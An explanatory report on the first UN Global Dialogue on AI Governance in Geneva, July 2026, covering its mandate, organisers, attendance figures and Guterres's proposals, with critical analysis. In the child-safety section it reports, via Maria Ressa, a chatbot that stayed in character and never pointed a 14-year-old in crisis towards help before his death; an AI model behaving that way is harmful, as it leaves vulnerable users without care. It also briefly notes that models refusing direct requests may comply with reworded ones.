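# The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, Geneva, July 2026

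## What is the Global Dialogue, and what is it allowed to do?

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual United Nations meeting at which governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss how countries should govern artificial intelligence. The General Assembly, the UN body in which each of the 193 member states has one vote, created it in August 2025. Its first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page. The Dialogue cannot make rules, draft a treaty or give orders to a company. It produces a summary, which two ambassadors write under their own names.

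A few terms help in following the discussions there. "Compute" means the specialised chips needed to train and run AI systems, and the data centres that house them. A "frontier model" is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Only a few companies have the compute to train one. The "AI divide" is the gap between countries that can build, test and govern AI and those that can at most use it. "Capacity-building" is the UN's term for helping countries acquire the skills, institutions, data and infrastructure to close that gap. Most countries on the poorer side of the gap belong to the "Global South", the usual name for developing countries, most of which negotiate at the UN as one bloc, the Group of 77 and China.

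### From an advisory body to a resolution

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, convened a High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023 and gave it twelve months. Its 39 members came from 33 countries, according to the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* page, and served as individuals rather than as representatives of a government or an employer. They published their final report in September 2024.

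That report, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), counted which countries had joined seven AI initiatives from outside the UN, among them the G7 ministers' statement, the OECD's AI principles and the declarations from the summits at Bletchley and Seoul. Seven countries had joined all of them, and 118 had joined none, a figure diplomats have quoted ever since. Those 118 included 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group. Every country in the group of Western states had joined at least one.

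The number partly reflects which texts were sampled and how participation was counted. The seven countries with a full score are the members of the G7, and no other country could score seven because one of the seven texts is the G7's own. The G20's principles also come from a club, and counting club memberships will always leave many countries outside. Countries whose only link to an initiative was through the European Union or the African Union were also not counted as participants. But the complaint still holds, since a state absent from all seven had no part in writing any of them, whatever the reason.

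To remedy this, the advisory body proposed a policy dialogue that would meet twice a year on the margins of other UN meetings, with one meeting focused more on opportunities and the other more on risks. It also proposed a scientific panel, modelled partly on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The dialogue's tasks would include the voluntary sharing of serious AI incidents, meaning those that had stretched or exceeded the ability of state agencies to respond. Member states later adopted both institutions, but the dialogue meets only once a year and its listed tasks do not include incident-sharing.

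Within days of the report, on 22 September 2024, the General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad statement on reforming international cooperation, with the *Global Digital Compact* as an annex. The Compact mostly concerns other matters, such as internet access, online safety and data, but the last of its five objectives is about AI. Under that objective, member states committed to establish an independent scientific panel and to "initiate" a global dialogue, leaving the details to later talks. They also promised to help developing countries "access, develop, use and govern" AI systems and to promote cooperation on affordable compute.

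Costa Rica and Spain led the talks on the details, which began in earnest with an outline paper in February 2025 and went through a first draft and four published revisions. CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, describes this process in *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. The Assembly adopted the final text by consensus on 26 August 2025.

A month later, on 25 September, the President of the General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, chaired a launch meeting in New York while heads of government were gathered there. Guterres, in *Secretary-General's remarks at High-level Multi-Stakeholder Informal Meeting to Launch the Global Dialogue*, described a system with three pillars: the Dialogue for policy, the scientific panel for evidence, and a fund, which did not yet exist, for capacity. He said that every country would now have "a seat at the table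 of AI", which had not happened before. Baerbock (2025), in *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*, made the case for the Dialogue by saying that a few nations host the data centres that power AI while most of the Global South stands on the sidelines.

The United States stayed away from the Dialogue's launch, a day after its representative rejected global governance of AI at the Security Council. Microsoft and Meta took part. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, by two analysts at the Washington think tank CSIS, judged that the American position greatly reduced the Dialogue's near-term relevance, but still considered the breadth of participation an achievement.

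### The terms of resolution 79/325

The Dialogue's legal basis is the UN General Assembly's four-page *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which diplomats cite as resolution 79/325. Its fourth paragraph gives the Dialogue a modest purpose: to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and lessons, and facilitate open and inclusive discussions. The stated aims are to let AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030, and to close digital divides between and within countries. The text therefore frames the Dialogue around development, with safety as one of seven listed themes and no mention of the term "frontier model".

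The Dialogue cannot cover military AI, so delegates who want to discuss autonomous weapons have to do so in another forum. In the June 2025 draft, this limit applied only to the resolution itself. In July, negotiators extended it to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue.

For the Geneva session, the co-chairs grouped the seven themes into four clusters. Each cluster had a minister and a non-governmental figure as co-leads, whose job was to open the session, help set its programme and help record its outcomes. The co-chairs chose the co-leads from 366 expressions of interest by almost 200 people and organisations, according to their letter of 8 June (United Nations, 2026).

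| Cluster | Themes from the resolution | Co-leads |
|---|---|---|
| AI opportunities and implications | Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications | Mark-Alexandre Doumba (minister, Gabon); Rashid Khan (Yellow.ai) |
| Bridging AI divides | Capacity gaps, including high-performance computing; open-source software, open data and open AI models | Dominic Alexander Smith (minister, Trinidad and Tobago); Jovan Kurbalija (DiploFoundation) |
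| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Development of safe, secure and trustworthy systems; interoperability of governance approaches | Paula Bogantes Zamora (minister, Costa Rica); Rebecca Finlay (Partnership on AI) |
| Human rights | Respect for human rights; transparency, accountability and human oversight | Óscar López Águeda (minister, Spain); Linda Bonyo (Lawyers Hub Africa) |

"Interoperability", in the third row, means making different countries' AI rules and tests compatible without making them identical. This is a worthwhile subject, but it is separate from the question of whether a given model is dangerous, and one session in Geneva had to cover both.

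The Dialogue involves governments "and all relevant stakeholders", which in UN usage covers companies, universities, technical bodies and civil society. These organisations could register for Geneva until 25 June 2026, but they do not have the same standing as states. Part of the plenary is a high-level segment for governments, and the consultations planned after the second session are also for governments. *UN AI Governance*, by Global Partners Digital, which works on human rights in digital policy, rates the process as only partly open to civil society.

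Each session lasts at most two days and takes place alongside an existing UN event, alternating between Geneva and New York. The Assembly chose Geneva for 2026, alongside the AI for Good summit, and New York for 2027, alongside the UN's forum on science and technology for development, now set for 3 and 4 May. The organisers must fit a plenary, the governments' segment, the scientific report and the thematic discussions into the two days.

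The Assembly provided no new money for the Dialogue. It asked the Secretary-General to support the Dialogue "within existing resources and mandates" and encouraged states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which must be public. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) points out that the process therefore depends on donors and on staff whom other UN bodies can spare. This matters most for poorer countries, because the Assembly left travel support for their delegates to voluntary contributions.

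The Dialogue gets its evidence from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel), which the Assembly created in the same resolution and which has 40 experts serving in a personal capacity. Once a year, the Panel must present a summary report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts at the Dialogue. The report has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the experts may set out what is known about a danger or the likely effect of a measure, but they may not tell governments to adopt the measure. The resolution doesn't require governments to approve the report, whereas governments go through the summaries of the IPCC's climate reports line by line before publication. This gives the Panel's experts more freedom but leaves governments with less of a stake in the conclusions. The Panel's first report, the Preliminary Report, came out on 1 July 2026, five days before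 the session.

### Why it cannot bind anyone

General Assembly resolutions carry political and moral weight but are not legally binding on states, as the World Federation of United Nations Associations (WFUNA, 2025) explains in a handbook for student delegates. A forum the Assembly creates by resolution cannot have more authority over states than the Assembly itself.

The Dialogue cannot draft a treaty partly because the Assembly chose not to give it that task. The Assembly can start treaty talks when enough of its members want them, by asking a committee to write a text that states may later ratify, as it did in 2019 for a convention on cybercrime. It gave no one such a task in resolution 79/325. Camelli and de Mooij, of New York University's Center on International Cooperation, describe the Dialogue as a "non-negotiating format".

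The Dialogue's planned outcome changed between drafts. The eighth paragraph of the third revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), from June 2025, provided for consultations on a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, which the Assembly would adopt before it reviewed the Global Digital Compact. CADE reported that this proved contentious. The next United Nations draft, dated 17 July, instead had governments negotiate a declaration that companies and civil society groups could endorse. By August the declaration had been dropped too. Under the version the Assembly adopted, the co-chairs of the second Dialogue are to hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas", as an input to the Compact's review.

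None of these versions would have been legally binding, but the negotiators settled for a less formal outcome. A resolution is an official act of the Assembly, and a declaration is at least a titled document with supporters, whereas consultations can end in a page of agreed language or in very little. Even so, the clause on common understandings is the only point in the procedure where governments are supposed to agree on wording. It applies after the second session, so the Geneva session was not meant to produce agreed wording and did not.

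The Geneva meeting could produce a co-chairs' summary, but not a negotiated declaration. Delegates negotiate a declaration phrase by phrase, and one determined delegation can often get a sentence weakened or removed, so the text tends towards whatever the least willing party will accept. But governments have agreed to the words that remain, and other governments, journalists and campaigners can quote those words back at them for years.

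Two ambassadors write the co-chairs' summary, based on their understanding of two days of discussion and the written submissions. Delegations do not have to approve it and cannot delete anything from it. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* includes an extract in which "the Co-Chairs observed" four areas of "emerging convergence", so the judgement is the co-chairs' own. A government that dislikes a passage can ignore it without breaking a commitment, which is why Global Partners Digital thinks the lack of negotiation reduces the summary's political weight. However, the co-chairs can also include proposals that delegations would have removed in a negotiation.

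According to the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a correspondent for the news agency AFP asked on the opening day whether to expect a joint statement or anything else concrete. In reply, the co-chair from El Salvador pointed to the summary and to an "AI Partnership Hub", a voluntary platform where states and organisations list projects they already have under way.

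The Dialogue could still have informal influence. Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* compares it to the Internet Governance Forum, an annual UN meeting that also takes no binding decisions, and says both can set agendas. On this view, delegates can form shared expectations of how states should behave, which national lawmakers or the General Assembly can later act on. That seems a fair account of the best case, but this route is slow and the Dialogue may not have long. The Assembly has reserved the right to decide whether to continue the Dialogue and the Panel when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027, and the Dialogue will have met only twice by then.

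### Who runs it

For each session, the President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developing country and one from a developed country. On 31 October 2025, Baerbock chose Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia to the UN in New York. They decided the main topics, selected the co-leads and wrote the Co-Chairs' Summary. Because the forum adopts nothing, these tasks gave them most of the influence over it. By Tammsaar's count, they had 248 days from appointment to opening. They spent about six months of that time on consultations, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions.

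A joint secretariat does the staff work. It has four members, which a United Nations (2026) notice of 15 June lists:

- the Executive Office of the Secretary-General;
- the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for telecommunications, based in Geneva;
- UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, which has its own recommendation on the ethics of AI;
- the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), the UN's technology office, which took over from the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy in January 2025.

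The arrangement exists because the Dialogue has no budget. The Assembly created no staff for it and told the Secretary-General to draw on what the UN system already had. Several of these bodies run their own AI programmes, as do many organisations outside the UN, which may be why the organisers took care to present the Dialogue as an addition to existing work. Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reports that Amandeep Gill, the Secretary-General's technology envoy, called it a "dialogue of dialogues" at a press briefing, where officials stressed that they did not mean to centralise AI governance.

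### Other meetings it is easily confused with

The best-known international meetings on AI are the summits that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and, in February 2026, India. National governments host these summits, which are not part of the UN. The series has been less universal than the Dialogue but has produced firmer texts, including declarations for governments to support at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris. Those texts are also voluntary, and the United States backed the Bletchley declaration but declined to sign the one in Paris.

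The ITU has held a separate event with a similar name, the "AI Governance Dialogue". Its 2025 edition took place on 10 July as part of the ITU's AI for Good summit. It was not held under resolution 79/325, which the Assembly adopted the following month. The co-chairs, from the United Arab Emirates and France, closed with a ten-point statement on matters such as transparency, technical standards and the governance of compute. They describe it as their own vision in *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025). The ITU later suggested in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that the ten points could serve as an input to the UN's Dialogue.

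AI for Good is a large annual summit with live demonstrations of new technology. In 2026 it ran from 7 to 10 July at Palexpo, the same Geneva convention centre as the Dialogue, and its first day was the Dialogue's second. The World Summit on the Information Society Forum, a long-running UN meeting on digital development, also took place in the city that week. A quotation or attendance figure attributed to "the Geneva AI summit" can come from any of the three events.

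## What happened in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026?

### Six months of consultations

The co-chairs, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, began consulting in January 2026 through regional, thematic and online meetings. On 18 March they wrote to interested organisations asking for proposals on the session's themes and structure. The South Centre, an intergovernmental body of developing countries, replied with *Inputs to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). Aneja and Gupta (2026) report in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that more than half of the roughly 1,500 submissions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society groups sent the largest share.

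The best-known result is that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first (ITU, *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI*, 2026). The theme of transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked high, as did the social, economic, ethical, cultural and linguistic implications of AI.

The ITU's press release gives this order without percentages or the number of replies from each group. The method was probably a simple count. Respondents, including the OECD (2026), could pick at most four of the resolution's seven themes on the submission form. If the ranking comes from those picks, it measures how often a group chose a theme but is weak evidence of how strongly its members felt about it. A government that picked capacity-building may well have picked safety too. Governments were also a small minority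 of respondents. If all 193 member states had replied once, they would have made up about an eighth of the total.

The disagreement over capacity and safety may exist within countries as much as between poor countries that want capacity and rich ones that want safety. Many of the non-governmental respondents who chose safety probably live in developing countries. This is only an inference from the regions the submissions came from, since Asia includes rich countries such as Japan and Singapore.

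More than 500 submissions, about a third, asked for the process to continue after July.

### Monday 6 July

The session opened at about 8:30 a.m. with a ten-minute performance by the composer Gadi Sassoon, who used AI agents and robotics on stage. López then told delegates that countries need skills, infrastructure, institutions and money, as well as a place in the room, to take part effectively. Tammsaar said the aim was to understand differences and find common ground. He hoped for a "San Francisco moment" for AI, a reference to the city where states signed the UN Charter in 1945. António Guterres gave the main speech and set out priorities on safety, human rights, capacity and transparency, according to the transcript in the UN's *Setting the Scene*.

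The Panel had the next hour to present its Preliminary Report. The Panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The programme in the Internet Society's *HYBRID 6-7 JUL 05:00 UTC* (2026) listed them and a speaker from each of the Panel's seven working groups, which left less than seven minutes per person. They mainly warned that safeguards are falling behind what AI systems can do.

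Governments then had two hours to make statements under the title "Harnessing the benefits of AI for all through inclusive and interoperable approaches", followed by an hour for a mixed group. The speakers on the programme included Nigeria's digital minister, Bosun Tijani; Yi Zeng, a Chinese AI researcher; Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI testing organisation Humane Intelligence; and Whitney Baird, head of the United States Council for International Business.

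After lunch, delegates split between two thematic discussions of three hours each. In "AI opportunities and implications", Gabon's minister, Mark-Alexandre Doumba, argued that poorer economies cannot copy how the largest ones build AI and should develop smaller systems suited to local needs. His co-lead, Rashid Khan, said the world has plenty of principles and ambition but lacks practical mechanisms, and asked speakers to describe what had worked in their countries and under what conditions.

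Estonia's president, Alar Karis, described his country's use of AI in schools in a conversation with Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the head of the ITU. Estonia first trained its teachers to use AI and then brought it into upper secondary schools. OpenAI and Google supplied a version for schools that discusses a question with pupils instead of simply giving them the answer. Teachers may still use chalk and a blackboard, Karis said, but they should know the alternatives. Karis, a former molecular biologist, also compared fears about AI with the early fears about genetic engineering. But only a few dozen people could use the new genetic techniques, he said, whereas almost anyone can use AI.

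According to the same UN transcript, the UN Environment Programme's chief digital officer objected that the discussion's title covered six dimensions of AI but left out the environment, and asked the organisers to mention it in 2027.

In the other room, the programme for "Bridging AI divides" began with El Salvador's vice president, Félix Ulloa, and the head of UNESCO, Khaled El-Enany. Ministers from Senegal and Algeria then joined panels with business representatives and researchers, including one from the Russian Academy of Sciences.

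### Tuesday 7 July

The other two thematic discussions, on safe and trustworthy AI and on human rights and human oversight, also ran in parallel, from nine until noon on Tuesday. A country with only one delegate therefore had to choose between safety and human oversight, two of the themes that had ranked highest in the consultations.

According to the UN transcript, one speaker in the safety discussion linked the two days' subjects. The speaker argued that the countries and companies with the most compute also have more influence over which risks researchers measure, which languages they test and which institutions count as competent to certify a system as safe. On this argument, building testing capacity in poorer countries is itself safety work, which weakens the contrast between governments' first choice and everyone else's.

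The plenary resumed after lunch with a session on existing governance initiatives. The UN also launched an AI Resource Hub, which is separate from the AI Partnership Hub and provides a single entry point to the AI tools and training that UN agencies already offer. Richardson (2026), who attended for the G20 Interfaith Forum, reports in *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* that UN staff had counted 508 such tools, many of them hard to find and some duplicating others.

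Governments had another 90 minutes for statements that afternoon, bringing the plenary total to three and a half hours with Monday's two. If each of the 163 delegations had spoken once, each would have had a little over a minute. Delegations could also sign up to speak in the thematic discussions, but the limited plenary time helps explain why so much of the meeting consisted of short prepared statements.

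On Tuesday, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that 27% of people in the Global North used AI, compared with 15% in the Global South, and that the gap was growing. The last working session, from 4:30 to 6 p.m., was called "Dialogue of Dialogues". Governments and other participants used it to reflect on the thematic discussions and on how the UN's work could fit with other forums. A half-hour closing ceremony followed.

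### Who represented the main delegations

In April, the ITU's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance at Palexpo, Geneva, Switzerland* (2026) informed member states that Guterres had invited heads of state and government. Few accepted. The UN's *Featured Attendees (2026)* lists four presidents, from Bulgaria, Estonia, Georgia and Rwanda, and three heads of government, from Eswatini, Luxembourg and Togo. None leads a G7 country or a large developing economy.

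| Delegation | Representative | Post |
|---|---|---|
| China | Li Lecheng | Minister of industry and information technology |
| United States | Katie Strickland | Senior adviser, White House Office of Science and Technology Policy |
| European Union | Roberto Viola | Director-general at the European Commission |
| Russia | Maksut Shadayev | Minister of digital development |
| India | Kirti Vardhan Singh | Minister of state for external affairs, a junior post |
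| Germany | Karsten Wildberger | Federal minister for digital transformation |
| France | Anne Le Hénanff | Minister delegate for AI and digital affairs |
| Japan | Yoichi Iida | Special policy adviser, communications ministry |
| Brazil | Eugenio Vargas Garcia | Ambassador for technology and innovation |
| Saudi Arabia | Abdullah Alswaha | Minister of communications and information technology |

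The UN's published list shows who was expected to attend, so it is an imperfect guide to who came. It includes no American official, but Strickland spoke, according to Richardson and to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The list also includes no British or Canadian officials, but those governments may still have attended.

China sent a minister to Geneva. The United States, which had skipped the launch meeting in September 2025, sent an adviser. Strickland said that governments should adopt AI widely and treat industry as a full partner. Aneja and Gupta's word "peripheral" fits the US role, but their phrase "absence of the United States" is too strong.

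### How many people and countries took part

The published attendance figures differ by almost a factor of two.

| Who gave the figure, and when | People | Countries | Organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tammsaar, on the opening day | About 4,000 | Unclear in the transcript | 1,800 |
| Bogdan-Martin, on the first afternoon | None given | 170 had collected badges | None given |
| The co-chairs, just after the session | 2,200 | Over 100 | None given |
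| The Co-Chairs' Summary, published later | More than 3,000 | 163 | More than 1,000 |

The third row comes from the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), which describes a meeting with both co-chairs. The fourth comes from CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, which also puts the number of ministers at over 60.

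These figures most likely count different things. Tammsaar's 4,000 people and 1,800 organisations were probably registrations, since he gave those figures as the meeting was starting and later figures for both were lower. The 2,200 may have been an early count of people who had entered the hall, and the Summary's 3,000 may have been a fuller count made afterwards. It is unclear from the figures whether any of them include people who followed online.

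In the UN's transcript of the opening day's press conference, which was made with speech recognition, Tammsaar refers to "107 of the 170 countries". That may be a garbled version of "170", or it could mean that 107 of 170 registered countries had arrived by then. The second reading would fit the co-chairs' later "over 100" and Richardson's estimate of about 100 in *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 1, Part 2*. The best available figure is 163, because it counts delegations and the UN settled on it after the event.

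All 193 member states had the right to come, but at least 30 sent no delegation, so the common claim that all of them took part is wrong. Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 sat at the same table, and Guterres told the opening ceremony that 193 nations were stepping through the door together. Tammsaar acknowledged the absences on the first day, telling United Nations correspondents that the organisers still had to bring in the remaining countries.

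The turnout was much broader than at earlier AI meetings. Only 75 member states had joined any of the seven initiatives that the UN's advisory body examined in 2024. Even if all 75 came to Geneva, more than 80 of the 163 delegations must have come from countries that had joined none. However, many delegations were junior. Just over 60 ministers attended, and most countries sent officials or ambassadors instead.

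## What did Secretary-General Guterres ask for?

In his opening speech, António Guterres told delegates that AI was advancing faster than anyone could keep up with, including the people building it, and called this an experiment on whole societies "without a plan and without consent". The official text is in the UN's *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*.

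He gave three warnings, about speed, power and truth, which he attributed to the Panel's science. He said that AI systems now write code and act online with less and less human oversight, while public institutions know only how to govern machines that follow commands. He also said that a handful of companies and countries hold the compute, data and talent behind the most advanced systems, and that this concentration becomes harder to undo the longer governments wait. Finally, he said that machine-made lies can now be as persuasive as the truth, while liars can dismiss real evidence as fake.

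Guterres also thought AI could do a great deal of good. Penicillin took decades to reach the villages that most needed it, he said, and electricity took a century, but AI could compress decades of development into years if countries shared it widely. He argued that this depends on how countries govern AI, and named four priorities: safety, human rights, capacity and transparency.

Guterres's priorities only partly matched his warnings. He named the loss of shared truth as one of three dangers but proposed nothing on deepfakes or false information. Under "transparency" he discussed only the environmental impact of data centres, and did not ask companies to publish safety tests or report accidents. On capacity, he promised recommendations for a Global Fund for AI and asked states to support a new network of training centres.

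Guterres said that the internet took 15 years to reach a billion people and AI took two. He gave no source, and both figures depend on when the counting starts. The internet had about a billion users in 2005, so 15 years is right if the count begins around 1990, when the web was new. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and reported 800 million weekly users in October 2025, almost three years later. Meta reported a billion monthly users for its AI assistant less than two years after launch, but it had put the assistant into WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, which billions of people already used. About three years is therefore a safer figure than two. AI still spread several times faster than the internet, partly because AI companies could use the internet to reach people.

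### Common baselines for frontier models

On safety, Guterres asked for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. He did not explain what a baseline would contain. It would probably be a minimum set of checks that every developer of a frontier model, in any country, has to pass before release.

Governments would first have to agree on a list of dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. They would also need a shared test for each ability. A model that refuses a direct request may comply with a reworded one, so two laboratories using different tests can reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Governments would then have to set a threshold, the test result at which a developer must add safeguards or withhold the model. Finally, someone would have to check the developer's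 results, and other countries would have to accept that check.

Guterres said the benefit is that "safety travels with the technology". A country that imports a model would benefit from tests done elsewhere, much as an airline can buy an aircraft that another country's regulator has examined. Without this alignment, he said, "a patchwork of incompatible rules raises costs, divides the world — and protects no one".

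The point about costs is sound. A company that faces ten sets of rules has to run and document similar tests ten times, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. Some companies may also decide that a small country's market is not worth the trouble. But "protects no one" goes too far. If a country forbids its welfare office to cut benefits based solely on an algorithm's output, that rule protects its residents whatever neighbouring countries do. Guterres's argument works best for dangers that cross borders, such as a cyberattack using a model released abroad.

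Using the same tests everywhere also carries a risk, since a flaw in a shared test would cause every country to miss the same danger. Some participants replied that countries do not yet agree on what safety is.

Guterres called for harmonised rules, but only as minimum standards for the most capable models. Tammsaar had just told the same audience that the aim was "not to eliminate differences", according to the UN transcript. Guterres did not propose a treaty on civilian AI, a global regulator or a licence for developers, and he did not say which body should write the minimum standards or when they should be finished. The United Nations newsroom in Geneva made the speech sound stronger, reporting an appeal for "far-reaching, worldwide controls" and saying that any future agreement must be "worthy of global trust". Guterres had used that last phrase about the standards AI systems should meet,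 and had not mentioned an agreement.

### The AI Child Safety Pledge

The newest proposal in the speech was an AI Child Safety Pledge, with three rules for any system that a child can reach:

- Before releasing such a system, a company must test it for dangers specific to children, under independent oversight.
- Companies must keep their AI from producing sexual images of children, and must find, report and take down any that appear.
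- If a child seems to be in distress, the system must stop and put the child in touch with a person who can help.

Some of these requests had precedents. The 5Rights Foundation's *Leaders recommit to protecting children’s rights at first UN AI Summit* points out that the call for independent testing echoes an earlier UN statement on AI and children's rights. The United Nations reported that the ITU, the children's agency UNICEF and other UN offices had issued that statement together. The rule on sexual images overlaps with principles that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted in 2024, according to The Star's *Tech giants agree to child safety principles around generative AI* (2024). Two non-profits, Thorn and All Tech Is Human, drafted those principles.

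The rule on distress goes further. Maria Ressa, the Panel's co-chair, told the same session about a 14-year-old boy who died in 2024 after months of conversation with a chatbot. She said when he was in crisis, the chatbot stayed in character and never suggested he call for help.

The pledge is voluntary. The UN newsroom wrote that Guterres wanted nations to adopt it, but all three rules are duties for companies. A government could enforce them only by passing a law. No company appears to have signed the pledge by early December 2026.

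The closest thing to a response is the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of AI, which six UN bodies and a group of governments launched at the Dialogue. Seventeen countries had joined by 7 July, including Brazil, Canada, France and the co-chairs' own countries, El Salvador and Estonia, according to Global Issues' *New coalition puts children's rights at the centre of the AI age* (2026). According to UN News (2026), members committed to including children's views in the design, rollout and oversight of AI systems, and to treating this as a legal obligation under children's right to be heard. This commitment differs from the pledge because a company could consult children at length and still release a chatbot without independent testing.

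The wording of the pledge would also create problems. Children can reach almost any chatbot that does not check ages properly, so the testing rule would cover most consumer AI. No test of a general-purpose chatbot can "prove it is safe", because testers can find failures but cannot try every conversation. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download cannot detect what people later generate on their own computers. A system that stops when a child is in distress may leave the child alone when they most need help, especially in a country without a staffed helpline in the child's language. A company could partly fix this by keeping the conversation open until a person takes over, but someone would still have to pay the staff.

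### Human decisions in high-stakes cases

Guterres called his human rights priority "red lines". Apart from general statements about dignity and discrimination, he set one specific limit: in justice, healthcare and policing, "machines can inform, but humans must decide — and answer". By "answer" he meant that a person, not the software, should be responsible for the result.

He did not address this request to anyone in particular, but courts, hospitals, police forces and the governments that oversee them would be mainly responsible for meeting it. There was no text to sign, and he announced no follow-up. Some countries already have laws on this. The European Union, for example, has restricted fully automated decisions with serious effects on people since 2018, with exceptions.

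The usual objection is that a human can make the decision in name only. A judge who gets a computer's risk scores for forty defendants in a morning may accept all forty scores. For the rule to work, courts and hospitals would have to give people enough time, information and authority to disagree with the machine. A different objection applies in medicine, where a system may be more accurate than the doctor who overrules it. Requiring a human decision would then harm some patients, though they would still have someone to hold responsible.

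### The AI Environmental Transparency Initiative

Guterres had launched this initiative two weeks earlier, on 23 June, at London Climate Action Week, and he repeated its requests in Geneva. He asked every major AI company to measure and publish the carbon, water and land footprint of its systems, and to commit to powering every data centre with renewable energy by 2030. In London he told the companies to "come clean", according to UNifeed's *LONDON / GUTERRES CLIMATE AND ENERGY* (2026).

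This is also voluntary. Guterres said in Geneva that a few companies had taken first steps, but he did not name them. No list of companies that have accepted both demands appears to exist.

The idea came from a report by researchers at the United Nations University, according to the university's *UN Secretary-General launches AI Environmental Transparency Initiative* (2026). Kaveh Madani, who led the work, called the initiative "a gift" to the industry because published figures would let companies correct wrong impressions. He blamed those impressions on disinformation campaigns against AI.

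That benefit depends on a common method of counting, which Guterres did not set out. If one company included the water that power stations use to make its electricity, and another counted only the water that cools its own buildings, the second would appear to use less water even if it used just as much.

The renewable energy target has a similar gap. Data centres run day and night, so a company can buy enough solar power over a year to match its total use and still run on gas after dark. If Guterres meant renewable power at every hour, few companies could meet the target by 2030 without a lot of storage. If he meant yearly totals, several large companies already claim to meet it. Nuclear power does not count as renewable under either reading, although it produces very little carbon and AI companies have been signing contracts for it.

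Guterres supported the initiative by saying that by 2030 data centres could use more electricity than all but five countries, and as much water as the 1.3 billion people in sub-Saharan Africa need in a year.

The electricity forecast is reasonable. The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body that collects energy data, projected in 2025 that data centres would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, slightly more than Japan uses now. Only China, the United States, India and Russia clearly use more. The projection covers all data centres, including those that store email and stream video, so AI accounts for only part of it.

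The water forecast is much weaker. In London, Guterres had said "basic needs", as the Malay Mail (2026) reported, but in Geneva he dropped the word "basic". A common minimum for drinking, cooking and washing is 20 litres per person per day. For 1.3 billion people, that comes to about 9.5 trillion litres a year:

1.3 billion people × 20 litres × 365 days ≈ 9.5 trillion litres

The International Energy Agency projected that data centres would use about 1.2 trillion litres of water in 2030, or 2.5 litres per person per day, roughly what a person drinks. Reaching Guterres's figure would require counting far more water, probably including what evaporates from the reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams. That is a legitimate way to count, but most listeners would not guess it from the speech. Counted that way, a company could increase its water footprint by meeting the renewable target with hydropower.

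Carbon emissions from data centres are still fairly small. EM360Tech (2026), citing the climate website Carbon Brief, puts them at 0.5% of the global total and reports a projected rise in indirect emissions from about 180 million tonnes a year to between 300 and 500 million by 2035.

### The call to ban autonomous weapons

Near the end of the speech, Guterres turned to military AI, which the Dialogue had no power to address. "The Global Dialogue is about civilian AI. But AI does not respect that line," he said, explaining that the same models and chips were now being used on the battlefield. His main concern was weapons that select a target and kill without human control and judgement. He called them "killer robots" and said international law must ban them. This was the only proposal in the speech that called for binding international law, and he directed it at states.

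Governments discuss military AI in other forums. From 15 to 17 June 2026, three weeks before the Dialogue, the UN's disarmament office held an "informal exchange" in Geneva on military AI in general, the UN's first such meeting. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that participants discussed software that picks targets or recommends actions to commanders, including the Maven system that American forces used in Iran. Many feared that faster decisions would leave people less time to judge, leading to more civilian deaths and unintended escalation. Many also stressed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

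Participants in the exchange did not agree on what to do. They considered options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to voluntary pledges, but Russia opposed any binding measure and the United States did not attend. Both had already opposed the resolution that led to the meeting, which a General Assembly committee approved by 166 votes to 5, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

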